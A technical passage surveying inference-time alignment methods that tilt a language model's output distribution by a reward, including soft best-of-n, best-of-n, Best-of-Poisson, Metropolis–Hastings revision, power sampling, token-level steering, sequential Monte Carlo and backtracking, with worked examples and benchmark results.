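If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, C is at most sinh²(β/2) for any base model. This bound grows like (e^β)/4, so each extra unit of tilt strength requires about e times as many draws for the same guarantee. Verdun and colleagues show that n draws guarantee a divergence of at most ε if β is at most log(1 + 4nε). For ε = 0.01, β can be as large as 1.6 with 100 draws and 3.7 with 1,000 draws.

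A small calculation contradicts their claim that no rate faster than 1/n is possible in general. Suppose a base model passes a verifier half the time and β = log 3, so the exact tilt passes 75% of the time.

| Draws | Success rate of soft best-of-n | KL(tilted‖soft best-of-n) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 0.0354 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 69.4% | 0.0077 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 72.4% | 0.0017 | 0.031 |

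Doubling n roughly halves the gap in success rate and cuts the divergence by more than a factor of four. The errors in the probabilities are of order 1/n, and KL divergence is proportional to the square of small errors, so the divergence shrinks like 1/n². The upper bound still holds but is loose at large n.

**Expected reward still rises with β.** At a fixed n, this holds even though soft best-of-n is only approximate. Choosing among the n draws is an exact tilt of the batch, so the expected reward of the choice rises at a rate equal to the weighted variance within the batch. The distribution of batches doesn't depend on β, so averaging over batches gives

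$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{n,\beta}}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[V_{\text{batch}}(\beta)\big]\ge 0$$

As β grows without bound, the method always returns the highest-reward response in the batch, so its expected reward cannot exceed that of best-of-n. In the example with n = 4, this upper limit is 1.214.

| β | Exact tilt | Soft best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.064 | 0.844 |
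| 2 | 1.587 | 1.060 |
| 4 | 1.944 | 1.191 |
| Limit | 2.000 | 1.214 |

At β = 4, soft best-of-4 is almost the same as best-of-4 and differs greatly from the tilt it approximates. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues also show that the relative shortfall in expected reward is at most M/(M + n), where M = e^β/Z − 1. When the best response earns 1, rejection sampling needs M + 1 draws on average. With the example's rewards rescaled to that range, the bound at β = 1 and n = 4 is 38%, and the actual shortfall is 21%.

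### Best-of-n and its divergence from the base model

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n draws. The best draw scores no higher than y exactly when all n draws do. In the example with n = 4, the probability of returning A is therefore 0.6⁴ = 0.130. For B it is 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴ = 0.527, and for C it is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. The expected reward is 1.214, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.52 nats. A tilt with β ≈ 1.25 has the same expected reward with a divergence of 0.47 nats.

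Many papers have used log n − (n − 1)/n as the divergence of best-of-n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, so the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n.

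The formula comes from treating the reward as continuous. Let u be the share of base-model responses that score no higher than a response y. If ties are negligible, best-of-n multiplies y's probability by n u^(n−1). The average of log u under the new distribution is −1/n, so the divergence, which is the average of log(n u^(n−1)), is log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues show that when every response has a different reward, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent base-model responses are identical. That probability is tiny for long responses, so the formula is accurate for them.

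The formula can still be badly wrong with a verifier. Long responses almost always differ from each other, but the verifier gives each one of only two rewards. If a model passes half the time, this is the same as the two-output counterexample, however long the responses are. A plot that uses the formula will then greatly overstate how far best-of-n has moved from the base model.

### When best-of-n is close to a tilt

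With a pass/fail reward and random tie-breaking, best-of-n is exactly a tilt, because it leaves the relative odds unchanged among passing responses and among failing ones. The tilt's strength is the increase in the log-odds of passing, which is larger on prompts the base model already passes more often, where there is less room to improve. For best-of-4, the strength is 1.40 when the base model passes 1% of the time, 2.71 at 50%, and 7.01 at 90%.

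With continuous rewards, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by n u^(n−1) = n exp((n − 1) log u), so it is exactly a tilt of strength n − 1 by log u. It matches a tilt by r only if log u is linear in r. Near the top of the distribution, log u is close to u − 1, so best-of-n behaves much like a tilt by r when rewards are spread evenly. If a few responses have exceptionally high rewards, a tilt by r keeps favouring them more strongly as r increases, whereas best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely.

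Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, gave an early theoretical reason for the success of best-of-n. Making what they call strong assumptions about how the source generates strings, they proved that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to the KL-constrained optimum. They also compared best-of-n with this optimum numerically, at equal divergence from the base model. With more than 1,000 possible outputs and randomly chosen distributions, the divergence between them was at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, they only observed that it stayed below 0.5.

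Best-of-n may come closer to the reward–divergence frontier on random distributions than on real ones. Verdun and colleagues give an example with three responses, of probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, where best-of-n stays visibly off the frontier until n is about 50. Wang and colleagues cite Mroueh and Nitsure (2025) for the general finite case, in which best-of-n need not approximate a tilt. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the divergence per token still vanishes as responses get longer for sources in which each token depends on earlier ones. Even if it does, the divergence over the whole response could remain large.

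In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) relate the methods through limits. Soft best-of-n approaches the tilt as n grows with β fixed, and approaches best-of-n as β grows with n fixed. The methods all concentrate on the highest-reward responses only when both n and β grow without bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues bound the divergence of soft best-of-n from the base model by log(n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−β))). This bound is zero at β = 0 and rises toward log n as β grows, which is slightly above the bound for best-of-n.

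For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, derive an approximate tilt strength β for best-of-n, which is √(2 log n)/σ to leading order. With their correction term, 100 draws correspond to β ≈ 2.4/σ and 10,000 draws to β ≈ 3.7/σ, so generating a hundred times as many responses increases the tilt strength by little more than half. Because increasing n still strengthens the tilt, it is a poor way to use more computation while keeping the tilt fixed. If the reward is only a proxy, a larger n can make answers worse, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found on grade-school mathematics problems.

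### Best-of-Poisson

The n in best-of-n has to be a whole number, so the available strengths are far apart when n is small. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces Best-of-Poisson, which samples k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates k + 1 responses, and returns the one with the highest reward. The average number of responses is μ + 1, and μ can be any positive number, so the strength can be adjusted continuously.

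If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, best-of-(k + 1) multiplies the probability of a response with reward u by (k + 1)u^k. Averaging this over k gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}\,(k+1)\,u^k=(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

Randomizing the number of draws replaces a power of u with an exponential, apart from the slowly varying factor μu + 1. At equal expected reward, Best-of-Poisson's divergence from the base model exceeds the tilt's by at most 0.007 nats. Ordinary best-of-n is also close for uniform rewards, with an excess of 0.02 nats at n = 2 and 0.004 at n = 11, so the main advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can vary continuously.

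The paper argues that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality, because any continuous reward can be replaced by its percentile. This holds for analysing the method, which uses only the ranking of responses, but the replacement changes the target from a tilt by raw reward to a tilt by percentile. If one response has a reward of 100 and the next best has 2, their percentiles may be almost equal. Best-of-Poisson will then treat the two responses almost equally, whereas a tilt by raw reward would not.

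### Revising a response with a Markov chain

Markov chain methods start from one response and revise it repeatedly, so they can keep a promising beginning while trying new endings. Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, works as follows:

1. Generate a response from the base model.
2. Pick a position in the current response uniformly at random. Keep the tokens before it and let the base model generate a new ending.
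3. Score the revised response y′ and accept it in place of the current response y with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;e^{\beta[r(y')-r(y)]}\,\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

4. If the revision fails the test, keep y. Either way, return to step 2.

This is an instance of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, in which acceptance probabilities are set so that each step leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. In general, they depend on the target probabilities of y and y′ and the probabilities of proposing each from the other. Here the base model generates the new endings, so its probabilities cancel, leaving only the reward difference and the lengths |y| and |y′|. The length ratio appears because the chance of picking a given position is one over the length. QAlign therefore needs neither Z nor the model's token probabilities, and works with a model available only through a text interface that can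 continue a partial response.

At β = 1, the chain accepts a revision that scores 0.5 lower 61% of the time if it is the same length as the current response, and 30% of the time if it is twice as long. The chain must sometimes accept worse responses, because if it accepted only improvements, it would search for a maximum instead of sampling.

A step never increases KL(chain‖tilted), and the distribution of the current response converges to the tilted distribution, but convergence can be slow. In a response of 200 tokens, only one revision in ten changes any of the first 20 tokens, so a bad opening can remain for many steps. Successive responses also share their beginnings, so 1,000 steps provide less information than 1,000 independent samples.

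Faria and Smith tuned the tilt strength on 128 training problems so that the chain accepted about half its revisions. This gave β = 2 in their general experiments, which they write as 0.5 because they divide by the parameter. The base model was Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, and each method generated 1,024 responses per question. The table gives percent accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH500), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval), and their average with two question-answering benchmarks.

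| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Majority vote, no reward | 49.4 | 86.3 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Majority vote weighted by exp(βr) | 53.0 | 85.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| Majority vote, DPO-trained model | 55.8 | 87.9 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

QAlign answers by voting over all the responses in the chain, or by choosing the most typical response when the task has no single short answer. Much of the large gap between QAlign and best-of-n therefore comes from voting, which scores 62.3 without any reward. The weighted vote is a better comparison because it targets the same tilted distribution using independent draws. QAlign beats it by 7.9 points on average, or by 3.3 without IFEval, where the weighted vote does unusually badly. This suggests that revising responses reached parts of the tilted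 distribution that independent draws missed, but benchmark accuracy can't show whether the chain had converged.

### Sampling from a power of the base model

The reward can also be the model's own log-probability. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) samples from the *power distribution*, which is proportional to p(y)^α. Since p^α = p · exp((α − 1) log p), this is a tilt of the base model with reward log p(y) and strength α − 1. By the variance identity, the expected log-probability of a response rises with α at a rate equal to the variance of the log-probability. The identity does not imply that accuracy rises too.

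Sampling at temperature 1/α gives a different distribution from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole response to the power α and then normalises once. Temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to the power α and renormalises at every step. Suppose a model starts with token *a* 40% of the time and always continues in the same way, and starts with *b* 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two continuations. The three responses have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With α = 4, the power distribution starts with *a* 61% of the time, because the most likely full response starts with *a*. Sampling at temperature 1/4 starts with *a* only 16% of the time, because *b* is the more likely first token.

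Karan and Du use a Metropolis–Hastings chain like QAlign's, with two differences. Their chain generates new endings at temperature 1/α, so the acceptance rule must include the model's token probabilities. It also builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens and attempts ten revisions after adding each block, which avoids starting from a long, poor response. With α = 4, the chain generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average response on MATH500.

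The table compares accuracy in percent with GRPO training on mathematics. HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
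| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling comes close to GRPO on mathematics for the Qwen models and beats it on programming, which was not part of GRPO's training. Most of the improvement over the base model comes from low temperature alone, which requires no extra computation. Power sampling's most striking win over GRPO, on HumanEval with Phi, is partly due to GRPO training having made the model worse. Karan and Du also found that power sampling kept responses varied. With many attempts per MATH500 problem, it solved as many problems as the base model, while GRPO solved fewer.

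These results have not carried over to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Base with the same α and number of revisions, using problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%. On 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.8% and ordinary sampling 9.6%, but always choosing the most likely next token scored 13.3%. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is highly probable under many language models, so a tilt towards probable text may well encourage it.

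It is also unclear how close the chain gets to the power distribution. Karan and Du warn that chains like theirs can need exponentially many steps, and accuracy that stops improving after ten revisions per block doesn't prove convergence. Longer responses usually have much lower probability, so an exact power sampler should strongly favour short ones, yet the average length on MATH500 rose from 600 to 679 tokens. In *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), Guo, Guo and colleagues attribute slow convergence to choosing the positions to revise uniformly. The power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain tokens, so they concentrate revisions there. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the chain with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial responses in parallel, and reports comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

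Wang and colleagues combine a power of the base model with an ordinary reward in the target p^α exp(βr). Sampling from it with soft best-of-n only requires changing the score of each draw to βr + (α − 1) log p.

### Why the number of draws grows exponentially

Any method that returns one of n independent draws faces a simple limit. It can return y only if y is among the draws, and the expected number of times y appears is n p(y). The probability q(y) of returning it is therefore at most n p(y). Taking logarithms and averaging over q gives

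$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le\log n$$

A divergence of D nats therefore requires at least e^D draws, which is 8 draws for 2 nats, 149 for 5, and about 22,000 for 10. Long responses easily reach such divergences, since an average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens.

Exact sampling usually takes more. The formula for the acceptance rate of rejection sampling, combined with KL = βm − log Z, gives

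$$\text{average draws}=\frac{1}{a}=\exp\!\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,p)+\beta\,[r_{\max}-m(\beta)]\big)$$

At β = 1 in the example, the two terms in the exponent are 0.297 and 0.936. Any exact method that selects from independent base-model draws needs at least 1/a draws on average, because the best response is 1/a times as likely under the tilt as under the base model. The limit q(y) ≤ n p(y) applies here because it also holds when n is the average of a random number of draws.

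Verdun and colleagues illustrate the effect of length with a simplified model in which a response has m independent parts and its reward is the average of the parts' rewards. Nearly all long responses then score close to the mean, and raising the reward by ε with best-of-n takes a number of draws that grows exponentially in mε². Selecting each part separately avoids the exponential growth with length, but requires a reward for every part. They acknowledge that language doesn't consist of independent parts, but getting every part of a long response right in one draw is still difficult.

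A Markov chain can escape the limit by keeping good beginnings, which helps when rewards reflect partial progress. With a pass/fail reward, the acceptance rule treats all failures alike, so if the base model succeeds once in a million attempts, the chain will take about as long to find its first success as independent draws would.

### What speaks for each method

Rejection sampling is the best choice when the maximum reward is known and an occasional long wait is acceptable, for example when producing training data offline. It samples exactly from the tilted distribution, every output is independent, and the acceptance rate directly gives the average number of draws per output. When the reward is a verifier's pass/fail result, best-of-n is just as efficient if it stops at the first pass. For example, raising a 10% success rate to 69% takes an average of 6.9 draws with either method, if best-of-n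 gives up after about 11 attempts.

For a learned reward model with no known maximum, soft best-of-n is the natural default. All its draws can run in parallel, and the wait is predictable. β sets the target distribution and n sets how closely the samples match it, though β needs to be small enough for the number of draws available. Best-of-n is better when only the ranking of responses can be trusted, not the size of the score differences, and Best-of-Poisson adds finer control over the tilt strength.

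Markov chains suit prompts that justify hundreds of generations and rewards that distinguish better failed responses from worse ones. Each chain makes its revisions one after another, so it takes a long time to produce a response, though several chains can run in parallel. Power sampling is worth trying when there is no reward, but low-temperature sampling should be the baseline because it captures much of the same gain using no more compute than ordinary sampling.

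## Steering generation token by token

A sampler can apply the tilt as it generates a response, by adjusting the probability of each next token. The exact adjustment depends on a quantity that nobody can compute for open-ended text, so practical decoders estimate it. With an estimate, the guarantee that expected reward never falls as the tilt gets stronger can fail.

### The exact next-token rule

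Let s be a partial response, also called a prefix. Its *soft value* is the logarithm of the base model's average of exp(βr) over all the ways of completing it:

$$S(s)=\log \mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{\beta r(y)}\,\big|\,y\text{ begins with }s\big]$$

A finished response has only one completion, itself, so its soft value is βr(y). The soft value of the empty response is log Z.

The exact rule multiplies the base probability of each candidate token a by exp(S(sa)), where sa is the prefix with the token added, and then renormalises. The normaliser for this step is the average of exp(S(sa)) over the next token. Averaging over the next token and then over everything after it is the same as averaging over all completions of s, so the normaliser equals exp(S(s)). The rule is therefore

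$$p_\beta(a\mid s)=p(a\mid s)\,e^{S(sa)-S(s)}$$

The probability of a whole response is the product of these factors over all its tokens. In the exponent, each intermediate soft value is added once and subtracted once, so only the last value, βr(y), and the first, log Z, remain. The product is therefore p(y) exp(βr(y) − log Z), which is the tilted probability.

In the running example, suppose response A starts with "No" and responses B and C start with "Yes". The base model then starts with "No" 60% of the time and "Yes" 40% of the time. After "Yes", it produces B 75% of the time and C 25% of the time. At β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 1 after "No" and 0.75 × 2.718 + 0.25 × 7.389 = 3.886 after "Yes". Multiplying these averages by the base probabilities of "No" and "Yes" gives 0.6 and 1.554, which sum to Z = 2.154. The tilted sampler therefore starts with "Yes" 1.554/2.154 = 72% of the time.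 After "Yes", it picks C with probability 0.25 × 7.389/3.886 = 0.475, so the overall probability of C is 0.343, as before.

Exact soft values would remove most of the computation that whole-response methods need. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) compares rejection sampling of whole responses with rejection sampling of one token at a time. The number of attempts depends on the largest ratio of tilted to base probability, taken over whole responses for the first method and over single tokens for the second. If the largest ratio is 2 at every token, the ratio for a response of H tokens can reach 2^H. Sampling token by token then takes about 2H token attempts instead of up to about 2^H whole-response attempts.

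S is hard to compute. A decoder could estimate it by sampling several completions of each candidate prefix from the base model and averaging exp(βr) over them. With 20 candidate tokens at each step and 10 completions of each, a 200-token response would require 40,000 completions. Ten completions may also miss the rare, high-reward ones that dominate the average at strong tilts.

### What decoders use in place of the soft value

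Most token-level decoders add a multiple of some prefix score to each candidate token's log-probability. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out that these decoders differ mainly in the score they use. They also note that the decoders don't match the tilted distribution's next-token probabilities, because computing those requires a sum over all future tokens.

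FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict whether a prefix will lead to a response with a desired property. It multiplies each candidate token's probability by the prediction for the prefix extended by that token. If the predictions are exact, this samples from the base model restricted to responses that have the property. The same classifier would work for a finite tilt with a pass/fail reward. If completions of s pass with probability q(s), then exp(S(s)) = 1 + (e^β − 1)q(s), so q(s) determines the soft value S(s).

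ARGS, a decoder that Khanov and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text without training it to score prefixes. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that this has no sound basis, because a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses can assign any score to a prefix without changing its training loss. In their extreme case, the reward model scores every unfinished prefix as zero and every finished response correctly, so the decoder behaves exactly like the base model until the last token.

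Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on prefixes, labelling a prefix as better if it came from the preferred response. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores equals the log-odds that the first prefix's completed response is preferred to the second's. Their decoder outperformed ARGS and controlled decoding on three text-generation datasets and performed about as well as models trained with PPO or DPO. They prove that it still doesn't sample from a single tilted distribution, because the normalisers at successive steps don't cancel.

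Controlled decoding, from Mudgal and colleagues, uses completions from the base model to learn a score for prefixes. RAD, from Deng and Raffel, also trains a prefix scorer, using a squared loss. With squared-error training on base-model completions, a network trained to predict exp(βr) learns the exponential of the soft value, whereas one trained to predict r learns the expected reward. Predicting r is easier because exp(βr) can vary over many orders of magnitude, and it also allows the same network to be used for every β. But steering by expected reward doesn't produce the tilted distribution.

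Newer methods steer by either the expected reward or the soft value. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) modifies the reward, then steers by an estimate of its expected value over completed responses. It approximates the whole-response problem by solving a separate problem at each token. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), which concerns diffusion models, estimates the soft value from stored samples of the original generator and uses that estimate to tilt each generation step. It collects the samples and fits the estimate only once.

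*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticises the usual training method for fitting the network's prediction at every prefix of a response to that one response's reward, although a prefix's value is an average over many possible endings. The paper instead fits only the combined prediction over all prefixes to the reward, and reports better value estimates and better aligned outputs. The problem with the usual method is noise, since squared-error training on single rewards converges to the average with enough data and a flexible network.

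Token-level steering doesn't necessarily beat simpler methods. Chittepu and colleagues gave several methods the same reward, which combined helpfulness with a penalty for harm. Best-of-n performed best among the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged.

### How a stronger setting can lower the reward

The soft value of a prefix is a cumulant generating function, like log Z, but for the rewards of that prefix's completions. For small β,

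$$S(s)\approx \beta\,\mathbb{E}_0[r\mid s]+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_0(r\mid s)$$

Steering by expected reward keeps only the first term, so it gives too little weight to prefixes with uncertain outcomes, even though a strong tilt could later select the good outcomes.

Suppose the base model starts with token *a* or token *b*, each half the time. After *a*, the reward is always 1. After *b*, it is 0 or 1.9 with equal chance, depending on the second token, so the expected reward is 0.95. A decoder that tilts each token choice by its exact expected reward, with strength β, starts with *a* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.05β)). If it starts with *b*, it then picks the second token that earns 1.9 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.9β)).

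| Strength β | Steering by expected reward | Exact tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 1.318 | 1.382 |
| 3 | 1.413 | 1.788 |
| 10 | 1.340 | 1.900 |
| 30 | 1.164 | 1.900 |
| 100 | 1.006 | 1.900 |

With the expected-reward decoder, mean reward peaks at about 1.41 near β = 2.6, then falls towards 1 as β increases. With the exact tilt, it approaches 1.9. At β = 3, the soft value is 5.01 for *b* and 3 for *a*, so the exact tilt starts with *b* 88% of the time. The expected-reward decoder starts with *b* only 46% of the time.

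The expected rewards here are exact, so there is no estimation error. They assume that the base model writes the rest of the response, but the decoder steers the rest too. At moderate strengths the decoder would almost always choose the ending worth 1.9, which makes *b* the better start. But raising the strength makes the decoder more likely to choose *a*, the token with the higher expected reward under the base model.

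The variance identity still holds for the first token alone. The average of the two tokens' expected rewards, weighted by how often the decoder picks each token, rises from 0.975 to 1 as β grows. At every prefix, the steered choice of next token has at least as high an expected reward, on average, as the base model's choice. Working backwards from the last token shows that steering by exact expected reward never gives a lower expected reward than the base model. This guarantee is weaker because raising β can still lower the decoder's expected reward.

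With pass/fail rewards, the main problem with steering by expected reward is that it guides generation only weakly when success is rare. Suppose completions of one candidate token succeed 1% of the time and completions of another succeed 0.1% of the time. At β = 10, the exact rule multiplies the odds in favour of the first token by 9.6, while steering by expected reward multiplies them by e^(0.09), or 1.09.

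### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) develops several partial responses at once, which gives it some protection against poor estimates. The partial responses are called particles. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Let the base model add a token, or a longer block of text, to each of N particles.
2. Give each particle the weight exp(score of the new prefix − score of the old prefix). For a finished response, use βr as the score.
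3. Draw N particles from the current N, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Promising prefixes are duplicated, and weak ones tend to disappear. The weights then go back to being equal.
4. Repeat until every response is finished, then return one with probability proportional to its last weight.

In the running example with the exact soft values at β = 1, suppose that two of four particles start with "No" and two with "Yes". Their relative weights are 1 and 3.886, so after resampling, an average of 3.2 of the four start with "Yes". Most of the remaining computation then goes into finishing those.

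Resampling at every step adds noise, so *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) resamples only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, and multiplies each particle's weights together between resamplings. If SMC never resamples, the intermediate scores cancel and it is the same as soft best-of-n. Frequent resampling also leaves many copies of the same prefix. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) restores variety by revising the particles with Metropolis–Hastings steps.

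Statisticians call the exponential of the prefix score a *twist function*. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) learned twist functions for language models and showed that the best twist is the exponential of the soft value, up to a constant factor at each step. With this twist, the prefixes at every step have the same distribution as the prefixes of responses from the tilted distribution.

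A poor twist increases the number of particles SMC needs, but it doesn't change the distribution SMC approaches as N grows, provided the last step uses the true reward. This leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the twist. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) suggests giving higher scores to partial sentences that contain words typical of the grammatical construction a teacher wants.

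Zhao and colleagues train the twist contrastively, raising it on prefixes of responses from the tilted distribution and lowering it on prefixes that are likely under the current twist. Exact samples from the tilted distribution are usually unavailable, so the method estimates the training update from weighted samples. A learned twist can also guide the choice of token directly, by multiplying the base probabilities in step 1. For a given twist, sampling this way minimises the variance of the next weights, because a particle's weight no longer depends on which token it drew. Zhao and colleagues used twisted SMC to find undesirable outputs of a pretrained model, write reviews with a chosen sentiment and fill in missing text.

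With few particles, SMC doesn't restore the guarantee that expected reward rises with β. Soft best-of-n has that guarantee at any batch size, but in SMC, β affects which prefixes survive as well as the final choice. In the two-token example, SMC with two particles that scores prefixes by β times their expected reward gets an expected reward of 1.25 at β = 3 and 1.11 at β = 100. If it uses exact soft values as scores instead, it gets 1.30 and 1.32. With enough particles, SMC with either score would come close to the exact value of 1.79 at β = 3.

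### How small errors add up over a response

Learned soft values are never exact, and a decoder uses one at every token. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which each response has H tokens and the base model picks each token from *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability. A response passes if it contains no *c*. The target is the base model restricted to passing responses, so each token should be equally likely to be *a* or *b*.

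Suppose the estimated value is 10% too high whenever a prefix ends in *a*, and exact otherwise. A token-by-token decoder then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance between the decoder's output distribution and the correct one is about 0.19 for 100 tokens, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this distance grows at least in proportion to the error times √H, where H is the number of tokens, until it reaches a constant.

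All of these responses still pass, so the expected reward doesn't fall, but responses with equal rewards no longer keep their relative odds. The second example does lower the expected reward. Each token is 0 or 1 with equal chance under the base model, the reward is the share of ones, and the exact tilt at strength H picks 1 about 73% of the time. The estimated value is the correct value from one token earlier, so it reflects every token except the newest. It is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, but it gives all candidates for the next token the same score. The decoder therefore samples from the base model, and its expected reward is 0.5 instead of 0.73.

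Errors don't build up in this way if the estimates are *consistent*, meaning they are the exact values for some other reward. The normalisers then cancel as usual, and the decoder samples exactly from a tilt by that other reward. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that consistency explains why earlier work found values derived implicitly from trained language models more effective than separately trained value networks, which ordinary regression doesn't guarantee to be consistent.

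### Backtracking

A late estimate gives no help in choosing the next token, but it can show that the previous choice was poor. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), makes use of this by sometimes deleting a token. Write v(s) for the estimate of exp(S(s)). From a prefix s, VGB chooses between two kinds of move:

- add token a, with probability proportional to p(a | s) v(sa)
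- delete the last token, with probability proportional to v(s)

The algorithm can only extend an empty response and only shorten a finished one. At each step, it also leaves the response unchanged with probability one half, a standard way to ensure convergence.

The walk has the right long-run distribution over finished responses even when the intermediate estimates are wrong. The prefixes form a tree, with an edge between each prefix and the one that is a token shorter. Suppose the edge above prefix s has weight p(s)v(s), where p(s) is the base probability of producing s. Multiplying VGB's move probabilities at s by p(s) shows that it picks each neighbouring edge with probability proportional to the edge's weight. In the long run, such a random walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of the edges touching it. A finished response touches only one edge, whose weight is p(y)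 exp(βr(y)) if the final reward is exact. VGB therefore visits finished responses in proportion to their tilted probabilities, and errors in the intermediate estimates affect only how quickly it converges to those proportions.

VGB takes many more steps than ordinary generation. With exact soft values, the forward moves from a prefix have the same total weight as the backward move, so VGB goes back as often as forward. Such a balanced walk takes about H² moves to first reach length H. For 200 tokens, that is about 40,000 moves, compared with 200 for ordinary generation.

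Rohatgi and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first requires the exact final reward and, at every prefix, an estimate within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. VGB then comes as close as desired to the tilted distribution, and the number of steps per run grows like H²(1 + ε)⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. A run may stop at an unfinished response, so the basic version needs about H restarts, for a total of about H³ steps. A modification reduces this total to H². A constant ε is enough, so the guarantee covers both examples above.

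The second guarantee needs only a bound on the average error, measured over prefixes from the tilted distribution, and allows an inexact final score. It is weaker because it ensures only that VGB doesn't make typical tilted responses too rare, not that VGB's distribution is close to the target. The number of steps grows like H⁵.

In experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues trained value networks on completions from the base model. On the *a*, *b*, *c* task, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target than token-by-token sampling, and its advantage grew with length. On a bracket-completion task, no setting of either of two block-based methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. The sequences were 32 tokens long, and each block-based method could consider up to 32 candidate blocks at a time.

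The results on ordinary code were less clear. Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, had to write test cases for a Python function. The table compares the outputs with the target distribution and gives standard errors in brackets.

| Measure | VGB | Token by token |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the distribution of lengths | 69.8 (8.0) | 92.2 (6.6) |
| Error in the distribution of object types | 0.0172 (0.0018) | 0.0137 (0.0031) |
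| Share of distinct outputs | 0.374 (0.003) | 0.370 (0.004) |

Only the difference in lengths, at about two standard errors, is larger than chance would easily explain. Rohatgi and colleagues also stopped VGB as soon as it reached a finished response, which saves time but can bias the output, so their experiments don't test the version covered by the proofs. They acknowledge that the benefits mostly come with extra computation.

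*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the idea to continuous outputs, where adding and removing noise replaces deleting and adding tokens. In a controlled test with an exact final reward, larger errors in the intermediate estimates slowed the method but didn't change the distribution it reached. When the errors were large, SMC with a limited number of particles kept producing different kinds of output in the wrong proportions.

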